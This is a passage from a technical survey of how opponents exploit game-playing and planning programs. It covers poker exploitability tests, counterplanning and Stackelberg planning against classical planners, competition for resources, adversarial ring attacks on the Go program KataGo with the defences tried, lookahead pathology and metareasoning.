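Full-size poker is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, so Lisý and Bowling devised local best response (LBR), a test that gives a lower bound. LBR plays against a program whose strategy it can consult. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards and updates them after every action the program takes. It then chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that neither player will bet again.

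Suppose the pot is 100 and LBR can check (pass without betting) or bet 100. Its hand would win 40% of the time against all the hands the program might hold, so checking is worth 40 chips. If LBR bets, the program would fold half of its possible hands, and LBR would win 30% of the time against the other half. Betting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 45 chips, so LBR bets.

LBR uses no abstraction of its own, but it looks only one action ahead. Because it plays legal poker, the best possible opponent must win at least as much as LBR does. The table shows LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand when it bet only in the last two rounds. Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 competition, and Hyperborean was an earlier competitor. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that merged no hands but whose simplified game included only pot-sized and all-in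 bets.

| Bets available to LBR | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Program with unmerged hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pot-sized and all-in | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 sizes | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses only 750. Every match among the top three programs of 2016 had a margin of less than 24, so the competition gave almost no indication of how weak they were against an informed opponent. Act1 was the least exploitable program in the test, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

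Merged hands caused most of the losses in the competition programs. Hyperborean lost 4,789 when LBR used only the bet sizes in Hyperborean's own model, and LBR gained nothing more from using additional sizes.

The program with unmerged hands gives cleaner evidence about missing bets. The best possible opponent could win only 90 from it when limited to the bets in the program's model, but LBR won 2,403 using other sizes. With just five sizes (the minimum bet, all-in, and two, four and eight times the pot), LBR won 1,849. A random reading rule reduced the loss from 2,403 only to about 1,981. Since memory was limited, a designer could use it to distinguish hands or bets, and an informed opponent could win heavily either way.

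With 56 bet sizes, LBR can need about 74,000 times as much computation as an ordinary match, because it checks what the program would do with every possible hand. Its results measure the size of the weakness, but the attacker that ignored its cards is better evidence of how little computation an opponent needs to exploit the weakness.

### Solving the game again with the real bet in it

Nested subgame solving is a more thorough repair that avoids translation. When the opponent bets 80, the program builds a new, smaller game that starts just after that bet, solves it and plays the solution. It does the same for any later unfamiliar bet.

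The right reply in poker depends on what the opponent could have done instead. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a coin that only the opponent sees. The opponent can sell the coin, which earns 0.5 for heads and loses 0.5 for tails, or make the planner guess which side it shows. The opponent wins 1 if the guess is wrong and loses 1 if it is right. The planner should guess heads 25% of the time, because the opponent then does equally well with either option. If the payoffs for selling heads and tails are swapped, the planner should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing game is the same.

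Now suppose the planner's stored strategy predicts that the opponent will make the planner guess on three-quarters of heads and half of tails. If that prediction is right, the coin is heads 60% of the time when the planner has to guess, so a planner that trusts it will always guess heads. The opponent can then sell the coin whenever it lands heads and make the planner guess only on tails, which earns the opponent 0.75 on average instead of 0.

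Claudico already used endgame solving, a method that relied on such predictions, in the last betting round. Ganzfried and Sandholm show in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that this method can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games. But it worked well enough in practice that Doug Polk, one of the professionals who beat Claudico, thought it was the strongest part of the program.

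Safe methods change the game that the planner solves by letting the opponent leave before the guess and take whatever it could have won against the planner's old strategy. If the planner always guessed heads, the opponent would leave with heads and stay only with tails, so that plan would do badly in the game being solved. Brown and Sandholm show that the new strategy is then no more exploitable than the old one. For an unfamiliar bet, the aim is to leave the opponent no better off than if it had made one of the bets in the model.

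Brown and Sandholm report that nested solving greatly outperformed translation. Nested solving was a key component of their program Libratus, which in 2017 became the first to defeat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. Libratus also improved its model each night of the match by adding bets that its opponents had used most and computing replies to them, so a gap that the professionals found one day might be closed the next. These updates can't help against a bet that the opponent uses for the first time.

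Libratus's model of the last betting round shows how much the program relied on re-solving. According to *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021), the model included six opening bet sizes for Libratus, besides all-in, but only three for the opponent. In Leduc poker, a similar imbalance produced the most exploitable strategy of all when the program had to translate bets missing from its model.

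Nested solving takes computation during the hand, and an opponent can trigger it at any time by betting an amount that the simplified game leaves out. It therefore doesn't meet the condition that the victim's computation stay the same, whereas random translation does meet it for the simplest attack. Brown and colleagues' depth-limited search later made re-solving practical even in the early rounds, so a program could play without any translation.

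Much recent research trains neural networks through self-play instead of storing a solution for a smaller game. Researchers also continue to work on merging hands, partly because common methods group hands by their current strength and ignore how they developed over earlier rounds. By 2025, researchers could compute exact exploitability for several games with millions of distinguishable situations, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. These games have tens of thousands of times more situations than Leduc but are still tiny beside full no-limit poker, where a test like LBR can show that a strategy is weak but not that it is strong. For example, the program with unmerged hands won 536 from LBR when both used the program's bet sizes, but a perfect opponent restricted to those sizes would have won 90 from it.

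## How can an opponent spoil a plan by taking the resources it needs?

Unlike the poker programs, which modeled an opponent limited to a few bet sizes, most automated planners don't model an opponent.

In STRIPS, the standard format for classical planning, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "the truck is at the depot" or "the bridge is open". Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it adds or removes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal facts hold. Extended formats add quantities such as fuel, so driving along a road might require one unit of fuel and use it up.

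Chrpa, Rytíř and Horčík (2020) point out in *Planning Against Adversary in Zero-Sum Games* that this kind of planning is often restricted to static environments, in which only the planner's own actions change anything. In such a model, a warehouse empties only when the planner takes something from it, and an open road stays open. A designer who uses the standard format makes this assumption about resources without having to write it down.

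### One closed bridge

Suppose a truck has 10 units of fuel. The planner finds a delivery route of eight roads that each use one unit of fuel, and the fifth road crosses a bridge. The plan is valid and leaves two units to spare.

After the truck sets off, an opponent closes the bridge. Going around uses 5 units instead of 1, so the whole delivery now needs 12. The truck reaches the bridge with 6 units left and needs 8 to finish.

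The planner worked out eight actions and the opponent only one. If there is no other bridge for miles, the opponent hardly had to search to find that action. The planner could have prevented the failure by loading 12 units, which takes no extra computation. The example therefore meets both conditions for an attack on a resource assumption.

On a large map, however, the right road to close may be far from obvious. Researchers have developed general methods for finding it.

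### Removing something that every plan needs

A landmark is something that no plan can avoid on the way to a goal. If we ignore fuel, the open bridge isn't a landmark, because there is another route. With 10 units of fuel and nowhere to refuel, every plan that reaches the customer has to cross the bridge, so it becomes a landmark. A planner with tight supplies therefore gives an opponent more landmarks to attack.

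Chamberland and Kabanza (2011), in *Heuristic Planning in Adversarial Dynamic Domains*, proposed a planner that would choose actions to remove the preconditions of an opponent's harmful moves, but they reported no experiments. Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks*, built and tested a method that works in any domain written in the standard format. It has five steps:

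1. Watch the rival's first actions and estimate which of several possible goals it is pursuing.
2. Find the landmarks that still lie ahead. If several goals are equally likely, keep only the landmarks they share.
3. Discard any landmark that the attacker has no action to remove.
4. For each one left, compare how soon the rival could reach it with how soon the attacker could block it. Choose the earliest landmark that the attacker can block in time.
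5. Make a plan to block it.

In their example, a fugitive may be heading for an airport, a train station or a bus terminal, and the police can set up one checkpoint. A camera shows the fugitive at a point that suggests the airport is the destination. Every remaining route to the airport passes through two more points, and the police can reach both in time. They choose the nearer one, to stop the fugitive sooner.

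Pozanco and colleagues tested the method on ten random problems in each setting. The table shows how often it stopped the rival, grouped by how much of the rival's plan the attacker had already seen. These results come from the fastest of the three planners they tried.

| Setting | Rival's actions | Attacker's actions | 10% seen | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivery | 9.4 | 1 | 60% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
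| Fugitive, 20 points on the map | 3.8 | 1 | 60% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Fugitive, 50 points | 5.6 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Computer intrusion | 4.3 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks | 8.6 | 1 | 40% | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Grid with locked doors | 12.6 | 4.5 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

In every setting except the grid, one action was enough to stop a plan of about four to nine actions. Waiting makes the rival's goal easier to guess but leaves fewer landmarks to block, so success is often highest after a moderate wait. Each setting had ten problems, so a difference of 10 percentage points represents one problem.

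The attacker's plans were short, but finding them took a lot of computation. To recognise the rival's goal, the attacker has to solve planning problems for every candidate goal. In the larger fugitive problems, this took between 210 and 323 seconds on average, even with the fastest planner. Pozanco and colleagues don't report how long the rivals took to plan, but the attacker very probably computed more. The attacker also can't do all this work in advance, as the 1997 player could, because it has to see the rival move first. This kind of counterplanning may therefore fail the condition that the attacker needs no more computation than the victim. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, used landmarks for recognition too, which made it substantially faster with comparable accuracy.

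The timing comparison in step 4 overlooks facts that are true from the start, such as an open bridge or a full depot. The rival needs no time to achieve them, so the attacker can never be quicker. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) points out this flaw and corrects the definition. It also assumes that the rival can't restore a landmark once the attacker has removed it. Under that assumption, blocking one landmark defeats every plan for the goal. Emptying a depot that someone can refill only delays the rival.

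### Finding the cheapest damage

Counterplanning looks for a way to stop the rival completely, but an opponent may also want to know how much damage it can do at each level of cost. *Stackelberg Planning* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018) models this as a contest between a leader, who acts first, and a follower, who sees the result and then chooses the lowest-cost plan still available. The leader tries to maximize the follower's cost while minimizing its own.

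The truck's map can illustrate their algorithm, leader-follower search. This time the truck carries 12 units. Before it leaves, the leader can close the bridge or the road around it, at a cost of 1 each.

1. With nothing closed, an ordinary planner finds that the truck needs 8 units. The search records the pair (0, 8), meaning that the leader spends 0 and the follower 8.
2. With the bridge closed, the truck needs 12, and the search records (1, 12).
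3. With only the detour closed, the truck still needs 8. The leader has spent 1 for nothing, so the search discards this option.
4. With both closed, the truck can't deliver at all, and the search records (2, ∞).

The result is a list of the leader's best trade-offs: (0, 8), (1, 12) and (2, ∞). If the truck carries only 10 units, the list shrinks to (0, 8) and (1, ∞).

Each combination of closures can require solving a separate planning problem. With 30 roads and up to three closures, there are 4,526 combinations. Speicher and colleagues use several shortcuts to skip most of them. If a closure leaves the truck's best plan intact, that plan is still the best, so the truck doesn't need to plan again. Once the search finds closures with a total cost of 2 that make the delivery impossible, it can ignore any combination with a higher cost. It can also focus on closures that would disrupt the truck's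 current best plan.

They tested the algorithm on 3,263 problems, allowing 30 minutes for each. In three kinds of transport problem, the leader removed roads. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, it added walls. In a simulated computer network, the roles were reversed, and the leader was an administrator who closed ports and patched software before an attack.

The search solved between 80% and 100% of Sokoban problems at every size, because a few walls were nearly always enough to make the puzzle impossible. It solved very few problems in two of the transport domains, where finding the follower's optimal plan took too long. When a faster planner supplied any workable plan for the follower, the search solved about 90% of the smallest problems in those domains, and the share fell steadily as the number of removable roads grew. But this version can overstate the follower's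 costs, since the faster planner may miss a better plan. It overstated them by about 10% on average, and by a factor of two in one domain.

Road networks varied greatly in how easily the leader could disrupt them. In many example problems, removing very few roads made the goal impossible. In others, the leader had to remove many roads to do any harm, or could do none at all.

In *Faster Stackelberg Planning via Symbolic Search and Information Sharing* (2021), Torralba, Speicher and colleagues reused information from one follower problem to the next, which reduced both the number of these problems and the time needed to solve them. Leader-follower search was still the only general approach, however, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024).

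The follower in these problems sees every closure and replies with the best remaining plan, so no later planning could undo the damage that the exact algorithm finds. Some of that damage doesn't depend on a hidden assumption, because no program can get a truck across a river without a bridge. An attack exploits an assumption when the planner could easily have prepared for it, as with the two extra units of fuel.

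Plan interdiction is a closely related method from computer security. An intruder plans a way into a network, and a defender tries to spoil the plan by choosing in advance which of the intruder's possible actions to prevent.

### Racing for the same items

In many contests, both sides want the same supplies, and each can spoil the other's plan by taking them first. Chrpa, Rytíř and colleagues (2022), in *Competing for Resources*, call these resource-competition problems. Only one side can take each item, and nobody can put it back. Their test cases are two fleets of drones collecting items and two taxi companies picking up passengers. Each side chooses a complete plan at the start and can't change it, as might happen if the drones have no reliable radio link.

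An ordinary planner would minimise the time to finish the whole job. In a race, the time of each pick-up matters more, because the rival's plan sets a deadline for every item. In one example from the paper, the rival takes an item at time 3 with probability 0.6 and at time 7 with probability 0.4, and losing the item carries a penalty of 100. The agent's expected penalty is 0 if it arrives before time 3, 60 if it arrives between 3 and 7, and 100 if it arrives after 7. A coin toss settles ties, so the expected penalty is 30 for arriving at exactly 3 and 80 for arriving at exactly 7.

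To find out which deadlines it can meet, the planner calculates the earliest time each action could start. It assigns time zero to every fact that is true at the start. An action can start once the last of its preconditions becomes true, so the planner repeatedly takes the action that can start soonest and records when its effects appear. The calculation in the 2020 paper never removes a fact, so a drone that has flown to one item still counts as being at its base. The times may therefore be too early but never too late. If even the earliest time for an item is later than all the rival's possible times, the planner can ignore that item without missing a better plan.

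The planner also has to decide which vehicle goes for which item and in what order. A greedy method adds one pick-up at a time, always the one with the lowest estimated cost. A local search then tries to improve the result by swapping pick-ups at random.

Even a good plan is risky if a rival can predict it. Suppose two items, A and B, are five minutes apart. One drone is four minutes from A and five from B, while its rival is six minutes from A and seven from B. If the nearer drone goes to A first, it reaches B after nine minutes. A rival that predicts this flies straight to B and takes it after seven. If the rival guesses wrongly and flies to A, the nearer drone gets both items. The same is true with A and B swapped if the nearer drone starts with B. A predictable drone therefore gets one item, while a drone that chooses its first target by a coin toss gets 1.5 on average, whichever item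 the rival flies to first.

For larger problems, Chrpa and colleagues find such mixtures with an algorithm called Double Oracle. Each side starts with one or a few plans. The algorithm computes the equilibrium for these plans, finds each side's best new plan against the other's current mixture, and adds it to that side's set. It repeats these steps until neither side can improve.

The 2020 paper reports exact solutions for three drones and six items after 57 minutes in one layout and 43 in another. In the first layout, greedy selection took 17 minutes, but the strategies for the two sides had a combined exploitability of 1.72 items out of six. Adding local search reduced this to 1.12 and took 47 minutes. Exact solutions were infeasible beyond three drones, while the approximate methods handled eight drones and 16 items.

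Planning for each vehicle separately helped much more. In *Effective Planning in Resource-Competition Problems by Task Decomposition* (2022), Chrpa and colleagues first decide which vehicle will collect what, then make a small plan for each vehicle and combine them. This worked with up to 20 drones and 20 items, or 14 taxis and 14 passengers. Average exploitability was 0.13, slightly better than the earlier approximate method's 0.15. However, they could measure it only with up to three drones or two taxis, so the quality of the large plans is much less certain.

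*Competing for Resources* offers a faster alternative to computing an equilibrium. The planner samples times when the rival might plausibly take each item, then makes one plan against those samples. These plans beat ordinary time-minimising plans in all but two of the eight drone problems and all but one of the five problems in each version of the taxi game. Double Oracle took 9 to 53 times as long on average, depending on the number of samples.

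But the ordinary planner took less than a tenth of a second per problem, while sampling took at least six seconds. An agent that wins this race by modelling its rival therefore also uses much more computation than the rival. These experiments show that ignoring a competitor puts a planner at a disadvantage, but they don't show that an attacker with less computation could exploit the mistake.

### What protects a plan

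Slack, meaning spare supplies, is the simplest protection. With two more units of fuel, the truck could take the detour, so its opponent would have to close two roads instead of one. One more unit would not help, because the detour needs 12. Slack helps only if it is enough for the next-best plan, and leader-follower search can find those thresholds. However, the truck has to carry the extra fuel on every trip, including those that nobody tries to disrupt.

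A second supplier helps by removing a landmark. If either of two depots can provide the goods, an opponent who empties one hasn't blocked every plan. The planner usually has to give something up to keep the second source available, and an opponent can still cut off both depots if they lie beyond the same bridge. In the block-stacking tests, the attacker who had seen 10% of the plan guessed the right goal in only 20% of problems but stopped the rival in 40%. Pozanco and colleagues attribute this to landmarks that different goals had in common. A designer can look for these shared weak points with the same landmark methods an attacker would use.

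As in the choice between the train and the taxi, randomising works only if the opponent can't see which plan the planner has chosen. In *Competing for Resources*, mixtures of ten sampled plans were harder to exploit than single plans, provided that each plan came from enough samples. In the drone game, a single sampled plan was as exploitable as an ordinary one if the rival knew it. Random sampling still gives some protection, because a rival who knows the method and all its settings may come up with a different plan. But choosing a truck's route at random doesn't help if the opponent can watch the road and close the bridge just ahead of the truck. Randomising can also mean sometimes taking a worse route.

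Replanning works best when the agent learns of a problem early. At the closed bridge, the truck has 6 units of fuel and needs 8, so no new plan can complete the delivery without more fuel. The truck can drive back on 4 units, refuel and take the long way round. The delivery then uses 20 units in total, compared with 12 if the truck had carried enough from the start. Replanning also needs computing time and a working radio link, and the new plan may no longer be valid by the time the planner finishes computing it.

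Pozanco and colleagues assume that both sides stick to their plans, so none of the counterplanning results above include a rival that replans. Their success rates measure how often the original plan failed, and a rival that could replan would probably do better.

### How much the attacker has to know

All these methods give the attacker a lot of information. In the counterplanning tests, the attacker knows the rival's possible actions and starting state, sees every move, and has a list of possible goals that always includes the right one. In Stackelberg planning, the leader knows the rival's actual goal. The drone and taxi planners are given the locations and capabilities of the rival's vehicles, but not the plan the rival has chosen.

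The experiments don't test an attacker with a wrong map or a wrong estimate of the rival's fuel. The closest evidence comes from the grid with locked doors, where the attacker guessed the right goal in only 10% to 30% of problems and stopped the rival in at most 40%. That setting also required longer counterplans, so wrong guesses may not explain all the failures. In the truck example, an opponent who doesn't know the size of the tank can still see that the bridge is important, but if the truck carried 12 units of fuel, closing the bridge would only delay it.

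Recent work on missing information mostly concerns other kinds of game. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) studies a leader who doesn't know the follower's aims, but it assumes smooth costs and continuous choices, such as how hard to accelerate, which doesn't fit a road that is either open or closed. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) lets the leader choose at random at each step, which the original form of Stackelberg planning doesn't allow.

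An opponent may also know more about the world than the planner does. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) describes a ranger who predicts where elephants are and plans patrols accordingly. The poachers see the patrol plan and, in the worst case, know where the elephants are.

Suppose the ranger predicts 70 elephants in the north and 30 in the south, and can patrol one area per day. If poachers can reach every elephant in an area when it is unpatrolled, the best plan is to patrol the north 70% of the time, which exposes 21 elephants on average wherever the poachers go. If the true numbers are reversed, the poachers need only compare the averages for the two areas to choose the south, where 49 elephants are exposed on average because it is unpatrolled 70% of the time. Patrolling each area half the time would limit the average to 35 in either case, but would expose up to 14 more elephants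 on average than the first plan if the prediction was right.

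## Does more computation protect a planner, or better control of it?

More computation doesn't help a ranger who plans patrols from a wrong count of elephants. It should help a Go program, which knows the rules exactly and can check its judgement of a position by searching further. Go is therefore a good test of how much extra search protects a planner from an opponent who looks for its mistakes.

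In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network gives each possible move in a position a probability and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo uses this network in Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a promising line of play to a new position, evaluates that position, and averages the result into the estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition is one visit, so visits per move measure how much the program searches.

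### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. They could feed any position to KataGo's network and read its output, but couldn't see its weights. The adversary repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search came to KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to later ones that searched more.

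The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games, but only when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired version of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones with a large ring of its own stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

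*Adversarial policies in Go* describes one of these games move by move. The adversary played so badly that by move 9 KataGo rated its own chances of winning above 90%, and a strong human in its position would also have had a large advantage. On move 20 the adversary began to set the trap, which a human would easily have seen and avoided.

The table shows how often the new adversary beat KataGo without the passing repair. The adversary used 600 visits per move in every case.

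| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits is about 17,000 times as many as the adversary used, and takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The difference between the adversary's win rates of 82% and 72% could be chance, since each comes from only 50 games, but both are clearly below 97.3%. More search does help, but few users could supply that much computation.

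The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. Searching more than that didn't help and may have hurt it. This may be because its search assumes that KataGo moves without searching, so looking further ahead means relying on more predictions from an inaccurate model.

A person can carry out the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. The adversary loses to amateurs, so its wins against KataGo don't come from being good at Go.

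### A learned error that search only partly corrects

Monte Carlo tree search corrects a mistaken network slowly because the network decides where the search looks. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the rule behind UCT, the most widely used version. At each position, UCT follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(ln *n* / *m*),

where *Q* is the move's average result so far, *n* is the number of visits to the position, *m* is the number of visits to the move, and *c* controls how much the search explores.

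Suppose a losing move has an average value of 0.9, the move that would save the ring has an average of 0.5, and *c* is 1. If those averages stay the same, the saving move gets about 29 of the first 1,000 visits and about 85 of the first million. A thousand times as much search therefore gives it only about three times as many visits. These figures don't apply exactly to KataGo, whose rule also uses the network's move probabilities, but KataGo still spends most of its visits on moves the network rates highly. The positions it reaches contain the same kind of ring, which the network again evaluates wrongly.

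The attack easily meets the condition that the attacker needs no more computation than the victim. It nearly meets the other condition, that a correction removes the win without changing the victim's computation. From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the same adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. Retraining stopped the adversary when ten million visits had not, although the newer network was also larger.

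KataGo's fault lay in how its network evaluated rings of stones, not in an assumption about time, memory or search depth. That makes it more like the Othello program that ignored mobility than the programs that crashed in 1997. KataGo's design depends on a resource assumption only indirectly, in that it relies on a few thousand visits being enough to correct the network's mistakes. This is true in ordinary games but not when an opponent searches for the worst mistakes.

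### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Retraining protected KataGo only briefly. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the retrained version, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. The adversary still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so it combined information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, and Wu had suggested that this might be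 why it misjudged large rings.

| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, from a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
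| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, from a new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary take two stones and plans to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The mistake is especially strange because the network's input flags moves that break this rule.

Increasing the victim's search from 512 visits to 4,096 cut the new adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. But the other ring attacks still won about half their games or more, even when the victim used 65,536 visits. So a designer can't tell how much protection extra search will give without knowing which attack is coming.

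Defending against a known attack took little computation. Each retrained victim soon beat the adversary from the round before in more than 95% of games, and over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. But the defences didn't work against rings of a slightly different shape, which a human would find no harder to handle. The attackers also still took far less computation to train than their victims, with the gift adversary using 6% as much and the new adversary in the table less than 5%.

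The transformer's losses show that convolutional networks can't be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns by playing copies of itself. A copy that misjudges rings has no incentive to steer towards them, so the program is rarely penalised for the mistake. They suggest, but did not test, training against a varied population of opponents or updating the program while an opponent is still learning to beat it.

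The attacks vary, and it is unclear whether they share one cause. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work for general readers, one commenter thought they looked like a horizon problem, with the collapse delayed long enough that the network does not detect it. Wu replied that two of the attacks were still ring attacks. Both descriptions may be right, since the network misevaluates the ring and the search usually stops before it reaches the capture that would reveal the error.

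### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's developers released the first version to support transformers in July 2026 and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. In August they began switching the program's practice games to them. Their announcements don't include results against ring attacks. The published ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which wouldn't reveal a weakness they all share. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than KataGo and trained for far less time, so its losses don't show whether the new networks are vulnerable, but they are a good reason to test them.

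Also in July, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Press accounts describe careful play for territory and one big fight, not a ring trap, so the match isn't evidence about the weakness either way. Shin said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with that advantage.

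### When searching deeper makes play worse

More search made KataGo harder to beat, though the improvement was slow. Around 1980, Dana Nau, Don Beal and Judea Pearl found artificial games in which searching deeper leads to worse moves, an effect known as lookahead pathology.

This can happen even in a small model. Suppose every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The values of different positions are unrelated, and about 62% of positions at every level are won. The evaluation function is wrong 10% of the time, no matter how deep the search goes.

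A position with two available moves is lost only if both lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the evaluation function misjudges either of those positions, the lost position looks won. Each level of search can spread errors in this way. A planner misjudges 14% of positions when it searches two half-moves ahead, 19% when it searches four, and 25% when it searches six.

Nguyen and Ramanujan report that Nau and colleagues brought the competing explanations together in 2010. Pathology is worst when three conditions hold:

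- each position offers many moves;
- nearby positions have unrelated values;
- the evaluation function can give only a few different scores.

Deeper search usually improves play in real games because nearby positions tend to have similar values. A chess player who is a queen ahead will usually still be a queen ahead after the next few moves. *Research Re* (2024) also says that deeper minimax search succeeds only when a position's value correlates strongly with the values of the positions that follow it, and cites several studies in which deeper search was associated with better play.

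Games that can end early may also be safer. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) ran the same program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised wins at various levels. A win that the search has reached is known rather than estimated, so it stops errors from spreading.

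Nau and colleagues found pathology, where deeper search leads to worse decisions, in certain parts of chess and in variations of the board game Kalah. An opponent could in principle steer a planner into such positions, but none of these studies tested this.

Nguyen and Ramanujan extended the idea to Monte Carlo tree search, which averages results instead of taking the best and worst. Consider a game with two moves in each position, in which every winning position has exactly one move that keeps the win. Suppose the planner is in a winning position. After the opponent's reply, all the positions that follow the planner's winning move are still wins for the planner, compared with half of those that follow its losing move. After each player moves again, the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and after another move each, they are about 69% and 66%. The two moves therefore become harder to tell apart as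 a search that averages over all positions goes deeper, even if it evaluates every position perfectly.

They proved that UCT has this problem in such games when the exploration constant *c* is at least √(*N*³/(2 ln *N*)), where *N* is the number of positions the search may examine. For 1,000 positions, this minimum is about 8,500, while programmers commonly use a value near 1. A sensible designer would not choose 8,500, because the search would then spread its visits almost evenly. Their experiments suggest that UCT can also get worse with more search in various other invented games.

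Searching deeper helps only if the estimates at the end of the search are good enough, as Kroer and Sandholm also found in small poker games. A planner that always searches as deeply as it can relies on those estimates being good enough.

### The value of thinking a little longer

Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes the fight in the second game that secured Shin's advantage. Shin had planned to avoid fighting, but when the chance came, he saw on his clock that he had time to spare and attacked. He said afterwards that he wouldn't have attacked if he had been short of time. KataGo, by contrast, reportedly had a limit of 20 seconds, enough to examine about 26,000 variations.

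Shin was reasoning about his own reasoning, which researchers call metareasoning. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard account of it for computer programs in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat each computation as an action with costs and benefits:

net value = expected utility of the action chosen afterwards − utility of the present best action − cost of the time used.

A computation is worthwhile only if it might change what the planner does. Suppose a planner's best move looks worth 10 and its second-best looks worth 8. Running a computation reduces the planner's result by 1 but shows that the second move is really worth either 16 or 0, with equal probability. The planner switches if the second move is worth 16 and otherwise keeps the first. Its expected result before the reduction is 13, so the computation has a net value of 13 − 10 − 1 = +2. If the computation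 could only show that the second move was worth 9 or 7, the planner would never switch, and the net value would be −1.

A program that controls its search well can beat one that searches more. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes an Othello program that chose which positions to examine by estimating how much each would help it choose a move. It soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions.

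However, the method has a serious weakness against a ring attack: it relies on the program's evaluation function, so it can't make up for that function's errors. A program that puts its chance of winning at 99% will estimate that more computation can add at most 1 percentage point. A planner that rationed its time by this rule would save it for close positions, which makes sense in ordinary games, but it would move almost at once in exactly the positions where KataGo goes wrong.

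### Making a planner overpay for its thoughts

An opponent can also attack a planner's estimate of how long a computation will take. Suppose a planner expects to gain 5 from solving a problem, and each second of computation reduces that gain by 1. Problems of this kind usually take two seconds, so the planner expects a net gain of 5 − 2 = 3. An opponent who can choose the problem picks one that takes nine seconds. The net result is then 5 − 9 = −4, and the planner would have done better not to attempt the problem.

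The planner may not correct its error as it runs. After two seconds without an answer, it can again estimate that two more seconds will bring a gain of 5, for a net value of +3. It is right to ignore the time already spent, which it can't get back, but it should use the delay to revise its estimate of the time remaining. If problems take either two seconds or nine, one that isn't finished after two will need seven more. The net value of continuing is then 5 − 7 = −2, so the planner should stop.

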